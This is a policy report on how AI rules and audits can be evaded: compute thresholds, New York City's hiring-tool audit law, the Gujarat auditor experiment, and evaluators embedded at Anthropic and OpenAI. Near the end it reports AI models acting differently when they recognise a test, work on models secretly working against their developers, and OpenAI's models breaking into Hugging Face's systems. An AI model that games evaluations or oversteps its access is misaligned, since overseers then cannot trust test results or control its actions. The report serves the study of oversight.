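N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to improve the parameters takes about four more.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Over 10²⁵ (EU)? | Over 10²⁶ (California, New York)? |
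|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| 100 billion | 17 trillion | 1.02 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 1 trillion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 1 trillion | 17 trillion | 1.02 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

In the first two rows, training on 13% more data puts the model over the European threshold but is unlikely to make it much more dangerous. A developer that had planned to use 17 trillion tokens could stop at 16.6 trillion and remain just below the threshold.

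Distillation weakens the measure further. A developer trains a large model and uses its output to train a smaller one, which can perform nearly as well on some tests. Suppose the one-trillion-parameter model in the last row generates 5 trillion tokens, and the developer uses them to train a model with 20 billion parameters. Training the small model takes 6 × 10²³ operations, 6% of the European threshold.

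However, the large model also had to write the text. This takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 10²⁵ in all, which brings the total to 1.06 × 10²⁵. Recital 111 of the AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, so the small model would be over the threshold. Distillation is therefore a less reliable way around the Act than it first appears, at least for a developer that uses its own large model. A company that bought the text from another developer might not be able to calculate the total, because it wouldn't know how many parameters the other model has.

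Training after the main run causes a similar difficulty. Developers often improve a finished model with further training on chosen examples or with rewards for good answers. The European threshold of 10²⁵ operations applies to cumulative computation, and SB 53 also counts a developer's later training. But suppose one company uses 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train an open model and another uses 2 × 10²⁴ to improve it. Training the improved model took 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations in total, but neither company used more than 10²⁵. Yew and colleagues add that a developer might spread training over so many devices that it could plausibly claim not to know the total.

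A count of training operations excludes the computation a model does when people use it. A model can often solve harder problems if it spends more computation on each one, for example by writing thousands of words of reasoning before it answers. A training threshold puts a copy that does this in the same class as a copy that answers immediately, because both have the same training total.

The RAISE Act addresses some of these problems. According to Mondaq's description of the version that Governor Kathy Hochul and legislative leaders agreed on in December 2025, the act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. It also covers smaller models distilled from them, whatever their own training compute. The threshold does not count computation during use, but a developer's safety plan must describe how it tests for the risks of running the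 model with more computing power.

The RAISE Act applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, the same figure as in SB 53. Revenue is easier to check than the number of operations used in training, since companies already record it for their accounts. But it is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. A new company with $2 billion from investors and hardly any customers could train a model using far more than 10²⁶ operations and have no duties under the act.

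### In defence of bright lines

A compute threshold can be useful even if it measures danger poorly, because it is easy to apply. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, and an authority can roughly check the figure from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. If 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for 30 days, they perform about 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the EU threshold of 10²⁵. The authority needs accurate records of the hardware, but it doesn't have to decide whether the model is dangerous.

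Broader standards can also be disputed. The original AI Act classified some systems as high-risk because they were "safety components" of products. The 2026 amendment narrowed that definition because the European Union found it too unclear for providers to tell whether their systems qualified. Systems used only for convenience or efficiency no longer count, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. Companies can now argue about what a failure would endanger. The RAISE Act's rule on distilled models has a similar weakness, because it applies only if the smaller model has "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the larger one. A developer whose distilled model does somewhat worse on a few tests can claim that it isn't similar enough.

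Staying below a threshold isn't always cheating. If a developer makes a smaller, less capable model to avoid the extra duties, the law has arguably worked. Yew and colleagues accept that loopholes may be unavoidable in written law, and that some lead to useful inventions. Techniques that get more out of less computation are valuable for reasons unrelated to regulation. This makes intent hard to prove, since a developer can nearly always say that it wanted a cheaper model.

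Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to belong to the systemic-risk class, and a model below that threshold can still qualify if its capabilities are high enough. This lets the Commission include a powerful distilled model or one whose developer stopped training just short of the threshold. But the Commission would have to show that the model is highly capable, and the developer will usually have run most of the tests.

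## New York City's audit law for hiring software, from statute to practice

New York City has the best-documented AI law that lets regulated parties decide whether they have any duties. In July 2023, the city became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial software, specifically the programs employers use to choose among job applicants. Researchers began looking for the audits within a week.

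### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* allows an employer to use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use the tool, and tell them which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. The auditor can't work for the employer or the software's vendor, or have a financial interest in either, apart from the audit fee.

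The law covers screening at any stage, so it can apply to a program that picks which applicants get an interview, even if a person makes the final choice. It does not cover searching for candidates, and according to guidance in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an employer can use the same kind of software on a bank of résumés without an audit, as long as the people in it haven't applied for a specific job.

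Most employers rent these programs from a vendor, and the vendor has no duties under the law. A vendor may commission an audit and share it with its customers, but each customer must still make sure that a valid audit exists.

Local Law 144 also sets no passing score for audits. An employer whose audit shows severe bias can post the result and keep using the tool without breaking that law, although other laws still prohibit discrimination.

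### Same software, different duties

The statute applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the department's rules, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds.

Suppose a bank and a hospital rent the same program, which scores each applicant. The bank gives the score 40% of the weight in its decisions, and gives the interview and work history 30% each. Because the score outweighs each of the other criteria, the bank needs an audit. The hospital weights all three equally, so it has no duties under the law unless it uses the score to overrule other evidence. Someone who applies to both gets a score from the same model, with the same flaws, but only the bank has to disclose anything. The bank could also leave the law's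 scope by moving seven percentage points of weight from the score to the other criteria.

An employer can't take this route if it relies only on the score to decide who gets an interview. But outsiders can't see how much weight the score gets, and many recruiters probably don't assign explicit weights. A recruiter might treat the score as one of three equal factors on paper but follow it nearly every time. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that industry lobbying helped shape the law's definition of a tool.

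### The search for audits

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023 they checked 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

The study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had posted both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit. Most of the sample came from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the figure may not hold for shops or warehouses. The sample also included employers the researchers already knew had posted audits, which may have raised the figure.

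Outsiders can't tell whether the other 95% broke the law, because they can't tell which of these employers it covers. Wright and colleagues coined the term null compliance for this gap in what the public knows. Each employer is still either complying or not, and may know which.

Wright and colleagues give seven possible explanations for a missing audit or notice. The right-hand column shows how the text of the law and its rules applies to each.

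| Possible explanation | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It does not use such a tool | No |
| It uses one but doesn't know about the law | Yes, if the law covers its use |
| It uses one but has decided that the law doesn't apply | Only if that decision is wrong |
| It accepts that the law applies but is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses the tool |
| It had an audit done but keeps the result private to limit its legal risk | Yes, if it uses the tool |
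| It had an audit done and sends notices by email or post | Not by sending notices this way, but it must still post the audit |
| It posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, because the rules require a clear and conspicuous place |

These explanations leave the true rate of violation almost entirely unknown. The 253 employers that advertised city jobs without a visible audit needed one only if they used a covered tool, and possibly none did. If all of them did, about 95% of the employers advertising in the city had failed to post an audit where students could find it.

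Employers' answers don't narrow the range much. Of the 26 that replied to follow-up emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and nobody could check those claims. Two others supplied audits that the search had missed. Even a posted audit doesn't prove that the law applies, since one employer introduced its report with a long disclaimer that its tool was not the kind the law covers.

Gerchick and colleagues found more audits in a longer search that took hundreds of hours. By early November 2024, they had collected 44 reports containing 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, while more than 98% of the Fortune 500 used applicant tracking software, according to an industry report. Such software often uses AI, but some of it may only store applications or schedule interviews, so the gap doesn't show how many companies broke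 the law either.

Job seekers were supposed to use the audits to decide where to apply. But students with training that ordinary applicants lack clicked through an average of 19 pages per employer looking for an audit, and often did not find one.

### The impact ratio

An auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who move forward. The auditor then compares it with the group that does best:

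impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

In an example from Gerchick and colleagues, 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 40 women advance. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in federal employment guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group. The ratio here just meets that threshold, but if only 39 women had advanced, it would have been 0.78.

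Auditors in New York must calculate this ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Asian women. Of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues found in 13 distinct reports, only nine were below 0.8.

Auditors doubt the simplest explanation, which is that the tools are fair. In interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many, if not most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients that paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the audit. Wright and colleagues also knew of an employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

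Selective posting can change the picture a great deal. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and half of the audits contain a ratio below 0.8. If employers post 90% of the good audits and 10% of the bad ones, the public sees 45 good audits and 5 bad ones. The visible failure rate is 10%, although the true one is 50%. (These figures are invented.)

Counting low ratios, rather than tools with at least one low ratio, also makes the tools look better. Each of the 13 reports contained about 30 ratios, so a tool can fail for one group and still have 29 passing ratios. If the nine low ratios came from nine different reports, most of the reports would contain a failure. The auditors' impression and the published figures may therefore conflict less than they seem to.

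Very small groups cause another difficulty, because one more selection can change their ratio substantially. In the city's own sample audit, the only group with a ratio below 0.8, out of 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, is Native American or Alaska Native women. The tool selected 7 of the 17 women, or 41.2%, against 52.2% of white men, which gives a ratio of 0.789. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. This instability is a fair reason for the rule that lets auditors leave out any group with less than 2% of the data, but here the rule would remove the only ratio below 0.8. Employers in Wright and colleagues' study had omitted a fifth of all ratios on this ground, mostly for Indigenous groups.

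Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide failures too. Suppose an audit records that 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advanced, a ratio of 0.9, but leaves out 50 people who didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women and 10 of them advanced, the women's rate would drop to 55 out of 150 and the ratio to 0.73. The auditor has to report how many people were left out, but the department doesn't allow employers to infer their sex or race.

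When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison may have little to do with how the employer uses the scores. For example, if 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and these are 14 men and 6 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.43.

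Even if employers reported their ratios completely and honestly, the ratios would not show whether the law has reduced discrimination. Measuring that requires comparable figures over time, and the city keeps no central collection of audits. Gerchick and colleagues noticed employers and auditors posting each new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier figures. Employers also do not have to audit their human recruiters. One company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using the software the law covers for New York jobs. Whether its applicants there are now treated more fairly depends on how biased its recruiters are.

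### What an employer stands to lose

Each day an employer uses a covered tool without a valid audit is a separate violation. The fine is at most $500 for the first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. One continuing violation could therefore lead to fines of between about $182,000 and $546,500 over a year. Wright and colleagues give a slightly higher maximum of $547,500 because they count all 365 days at $1,500. Missing notices count separately, so an employer that also failed to notify 1,000 applicants could owe up to about $1.5 million more.

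Lost contracts and damaged reputations usually add to the price of breaking a rule, but under Local Law 144 much of the extra loss can fall on employers that comply, because a posted audit with a low ratio may help somebody sue them for discrimination. An employer that considers only money will then comply if

A + q × L ≤ p × F

where A is the cost of the audit, L the cost of a discrimination claim, q the amount by which posting raises the chance of such a claim, p the chance of a fine and F its size.

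Suppose an audit costs $20,000 and a claim costs $2 million, and that posting a bad result makes a claim two percentage points more likely, for an expected loss of $40,000. These numbers are also invented. With F at $546,500, the employer's choice depends on what it knows or expects:

| Employer's situation | Expected cost of complying | Chance of the maximum fine that makes complying worthwhile |
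|---|---|---|
| No audit yet, expects a good result | $20,000 | 3.7% |
| No audit yet, expects a bad result | $60,000 | 11% |
| Has paid for an audit, and the result is bad | $40,000 | 7.3% |

Employers with the most biased tools need the strongest threat of enforcement to make them comply. An employer that has already paid for an audit may still keep it private if the results are unfavorable, which fits what the auditors described.

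The sizes of L and q are uncertain. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a federal case over software that rejected older applicants. That is less than the maximum yearly fine in New York, but claims can become much larger. National Law Review's *AI Employment Law* describes a lawsuit against the software company Workday in which a federal court provisionally allowed older applicants to proceed as a group in May 2025. Both cases concern age, which the city's audits don't cover, so they are poor evidence of how often a posted audit would lead to a lawsuit.

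The legal risk has also changed since Wright and colleagues wrote. According to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, an executive order in April 2025 told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about practices that disadvantage a group without any intent to discriminate. In December 2025 New York State wrote liability for such practices into its law, though its courts had already largely accepted it. An employer with a bad audit now has less to fear from federal agencies, but the state law may encourage more claims. The article also warns that using these tools without an audit carries legal risks. Those risks would make complying worthwhile at a lower chance of a fine than the table suggests.

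Some employers can avoid the choice altogether, at almost no expense, by reducing the weight of the score until the law no longer applies. If the employer then relies less on the tool, the law has arguably had a useful effect. If the employer changes only the written description of its hiring process, it is still breaking the law and has made the violation harder to prove.

### The Comptroller's audit

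The chance of a fine depends on the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the department's work between July 2023 and June 2025. *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective".

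The department mostly waited for complaints. It asks people who complain to name the tool and explain what the employer did wrong, but a job seeker who never received a notice usually won't know that the employer used one. The department received two complaints in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a post on a vendor's blog.

The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's public information line, with questions and complaints about hiring tools. The same post reports that only 3 of 12 calls went to the right place, which matches DLA Piper's figure of 75% misrouted. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of the violation. Misrouting probably isn't the main reason the city received so few complaints.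 Even if only a quarter of real complaints arrived, the two on record would suggest about eight attempts in two years, in a city with millions of workers.

The Comptroller's staff also repeated the department's review of 32 companies that had posted audits. The department had used lists from Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union for its review and had found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations.

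The 17 potential violations may involve fewer than 17 companies, because one company can have several. The comparison is good evidence that the department missed defects in the audits it read. But because all 32 companies had posted something, the comparison can't be used to estimate how many employers should have posted an audit and didn't.

Wright and colleagues believed that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller concluded the department had this power but rarely used it. The department's reply supports the Comptroller's reading, since it cited limited resources as its reason for relying on complaints. Six months earlier, Mayuga, who then headed the department, had told the City Council that the department had received no new resources for the law and was not an expert in AI or discrimination (*Testimony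 of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

The department also replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is weak reassurance because it had mostly looked at employers with posted audits. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult technical experts and sometimes ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up ways of finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

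### A larger department in 2026

The law firm WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) describes the department's much more aggressive approach under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The city plans to add 71 positions to the department's staff of 450. In September 2026 Levine announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases.

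On October 1 the department and two other city agencies warned in a joint policy statement that companies can't escape responsibility for breaking the law by blaming an algorithm, according to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). WilmerHale mentions Local Law 144 as one of the laws the department enforces in this area, but the cases it describes concern other laws. They include a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash over workers' pay. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how automated hiring tools affect employees.

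The new staff could find more of the defects that the department missed in posted audits. Finding employers that wrongly posted no audit is harder, because investigators would have to establish how much weight each employer gave to a score. Wright and colleagues propose covering any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. The bank and the hospital would then both need an audit. Investigators would only have to show that each employer used the program, and the vendor's customer list could help.

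## Audits that depend on the audited company

An employer in New York that needs an audit of its hiring software chooses and pays the auditor, and can supply the data. These decisions affect the result even if the auditor is honest and competent. Developers of advanced AI models usually have even more control over their audits, because few laws set terms for those audits.

### How a company can influence its audit

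A company that can choose among auditors can look for a lenient one without bribing anyone. It can ask which auditor passed its competitors, or decline to rehire one that gave it a bad report.

Payment makes leniency more tempting. Suppose an auditor has *n* clients, each worth the same profit. If it honestly reports a violation, it loses that client. If it hides the violation, it loses nothing unless somebody finds out, in which case it loses all its clients. With a probability *p* of discovery, an auditor that cares only about money will be honest if

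p × n > 1

An auditor with 15 clients will be honest if the chance of discovery is above 6.7%. With three clients the chance has to be above 33%, and with only one client the auditor never gains by being honest. This calculation ignores the fact that auditors have consciences and some clients accept bad news. But only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, so an auditor that specialises in them can't have many clients. An evaluator that takes no fees can be in a similar position if it needs the company's permission to work.

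The company also influences what the auditor sees. It can share its test results but withhold emails where engineers doubted them, or hand over records too late for the auditor to read them. If there is no agreed standard, the company can suggest the tests it expects to pass.

A company that controls which audits are published can hide bad results. Suppose a product would fail 70% of honest audits and pass the rest by luck, because the tests are imprecise. If the company commissions three independent audits and publishes only the best one, it has a 66% chance of getting at least one pass to publish (1 − 0.7³).

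A company has little reason to fix the problems an audit finds if failing has no consequences. But harsher consequences don't always help, because companies have much more reason to look for a lenient auditor if the authority shuts down those that fail.

### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat had harsh penalties and dishonest audits. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether different incentives would make the auditors more honest.

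Since 1996, Gujarat had required many highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a private firm they chose and paid. The auditors visited three times a year to measure air and water pollution. Plants that filed no audit could be closed and have their water and electricity cut off, and auditors could lose their certificates for filing false reports. But the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

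The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. Nothing changed for 240 of them. For the other 233, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied the auditors' pay to their accuracy, which they calculated for each pollutant as

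(auditor's reading − repeat reading) ÷ standard deviation of the repeat readings

The standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, so dividing by it puts different pollutants on one scale. A score of zero meant the auditor's reading matched the engineers', and a negative score meant the auditor had reported too little pollution. The researchers averaged the scores and paid the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average payment at 45,000.

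Near the end of the second year, engineers also repeated measurements at some of the plants with ordinary audits. Across all pollutants, 56% of the engineers' readings met the legal limit, compared with about 85% of the auditors'. The ordinary audits had hidden roughly two-thirds of the violations. Auditors often reported pollution just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, for example in their readings for airborne particles.

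| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to engineers | 19% | 14% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more violations at plants covered by the reform than at other plants. The improvement therefore came from the incentives, not from recruiting more honest auditors.

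About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with reformed audits than at the comparison plants, mainly because they had reduced their water pollution. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty comparison plants, and capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. More honest audits mainly changed what plants did where the regulator was likely to act on the results. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities more than 70% of the time when it found pollution above ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when pollution was under 1.5 times the limit.

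Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package, so they couldn't measure each part's effect. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but every reformed plant's auditor became eligible for it at the same time. The engineers might also have started to collude with the auditors if the experiment had run longer. The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and that the benefit of cleaner air and water was worth $7,300.

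The reform did not get more plants to submit audits. Under either system, about 30% of the plants filed none in a given year. Plants that don't file usually say the requirement doesn't apply to them.

### What AI audits lack

Auditors in Gujarat had to measure airborne particles from chimneys against a limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and anyone with the right equipment could make the same check. Most of the risks that worry people about advanced AI have no comparable unit of measurement.

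Suppose an auditor gives a model a set of hacking tasks, and the model succeeds in 20% of its attempts at each one. If the auditor allows ten independent attempts per task and counts a single success as a pass, the model will pass about 89% of the tasks (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Paying auditors for accuracy requires a single right answer, but both figures are correct. The result depends on how many attempts the auditor allows and on the tools, instructions and time the model gets.

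Evaluators of advanced AI therefore often assess an argument instead of measuring something directly. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk of catastrophe from models that automate AI research. It published its original review and an updated one, and explained the differences. Readers can see how METR's judgement changed, but another careful reviewer could disagree based on the same evidence, and no measurement could settle the disagreement.

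New York's audits of hiring software are closer to Gujarat's, because they also measure a defined quantity, the impact ratio. The city could assign auditors at random, pay them from a common fund and have someone else recalculate a fifth of the ratios. But it would still need to know which employers the law covers. Gujarat's regulator had no definitive list of plants that needed audits either, but the researchers could start from its list of 2,771 plants with high pollution potential.

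Random assignment also works best when auditors are interchangeable. In the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms were working in the two regions, and more firms wanted to join the reformed system than it needed. But few organisations can evaluate the most advanced AI models, and developers worry that an evaluator will pass their secrets to a rival. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn a client's business, which would suit AI better than reassigning them every year.

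AI auditors have one advantage over auditors of factory emissions, which vary from day to day. A saved copy of a model stays the same, so a second team could repeat an evaluation on it, provided the company kept the copy and let the team use it.

### When the product recognises the test

Auditors in Gujarat arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could switch on its pollution controls for the day. Volkswagen used software to do the same in its diesel cars. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the software detected official emissions tests. It did so partly from the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is running on rollers in a laboratory. The software turned the emissions controls fully on during the test and weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen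 had sold about 11 million cars with this software worldwide.

Assigning laboratories at random and paying them centrally would not have caught Volkswagen's emissions cheating. Even honest laboratories with accurate instruments would have gotten wrong results, because Volkswagen knew in advance what a test looked like. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy between test and road emissions by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment on board.

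AI models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier joint work with OpenAI that showed this. An auditor can make its tests look more like ordinary use. It can also compare test results with records of what the model did for real users, but the company holds those records.

### Evaluators inside the AI companies

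In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar pledge. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that includes independent evaluation among its four safety measures. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* notes that the accord includes no procedure for these evaluations.

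The companies and the evaluators had to negotiate the terms themselves. On October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the main terms. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks,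 incidents and company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted content.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews the biological and chemical risks of Anthropic's models, is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access after its review. Anthropic may have good reasons to begin cautiously with a new partner, but an evaluator that hopes to move to a higher tier has a reason not to upset the company.

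OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on November 16. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors can receive some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code, training data and saved versions of models, depending on the evaluation. Under the terms described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

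| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff the team may interview |
| Goodfire | Models during training | The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish findings |
| METR | Model behaviour and monitoring in OpenAI's largest training run that uses rewards | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
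| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of whether trained models behave as intended | Six weeks; OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises these limits and adds that OpenAI can often approve the individual members of a team. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) considers the four assessors credible and welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily. But it argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. Both criticisms seem fair. Apollo Research can at least publicly describe the conditions it worked under, so readers can judge how far to trust a favourable report.

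Evaluators' funding varies widely. METR takes no money from AI companies and relies on donors and public bodies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up such evaluation. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding, which is close to the central pool in Gujarat, would be better. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but it also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in businesses trusting the technology.

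Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, although Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* notes that the company admits the comparison isn't perfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, while METR works at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it.

An invitation can affect even unpaid evaluators, as an earlier investigation at OpenAI shows. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating, but spent six days there over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered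 significantly worse than human researchers'.

The investigators praised the access they eventually got and stood by their findings. They said they had changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI, but had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. This is unusually direct evidence that control over access can influence a report even without a veto.

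### Audit duties in law

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risk. They can skip this if the model is similar to one that has already proved safe enough, or if they searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The developer initially decides whether either exception applies.

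The Code also calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice, as *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) points out. Two developers could therefore both claim to follow the Code, even if one gave evaluators the model's internal records and the other only let them type questions. The paper also finds that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time.

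The EU's Digital Services Act imposes a firmer audit duty, which covers AI when large online platforms use it to recommend or remove content. Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must commission an independent audit every year and give the auditor access to relevant data and premises. The auditor can't accept a fee that depends on the result, can't have sold related services to the platform in the previous year, and can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. If the result isn't fully positive, the platform has a month to explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or why it won't.

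The European Commission receives the full report, and the platform publishes a version that may omit confidential information. The platform therefore loses much of its control over access and publication, but it still chooses and pays its auditor. Nothing requires random assignment of auditors or repeat measurements, both of which were tested in Gujarat.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed the following year, does not require audits. Large developers must disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, so a developer that involved none can comply by saying so.

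### The dispute over mandatory audits

Supporters of mandatory audits want evaluators to have a right of access, so that they don't depend on the company inviting them back. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter in September 2026 calling for broad access, independent control over findings and protection from retaliation. A company can promise all of these voluntarily, but it can also withdraw them after a damaging report.

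A law could also make audit results comparable by requiring evaluators to answer a common set of questions. Transluce is examining OpenAI's own tests over six weeks, while METR has wide access to Anthropic. Reassuring reports from both wouldn't show that the two companies are equally safe, because the evaluators asked different questions and saw different evidence. Common questions would help customers and regulators compare companies even if the answers were imprecise.

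Opponents reply that nobody yet knows which questions to require. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) said there were no standards for what evaluators inside a company should see or how they should report. A law written now could oblige companies to repeat outdated tests for years. It could also create more demand for audits than the few qualified organisations can meet. New firms might then sell cheap checklists, much as some of Gujarat's auditors sold reports for less than the cost of the measurements.

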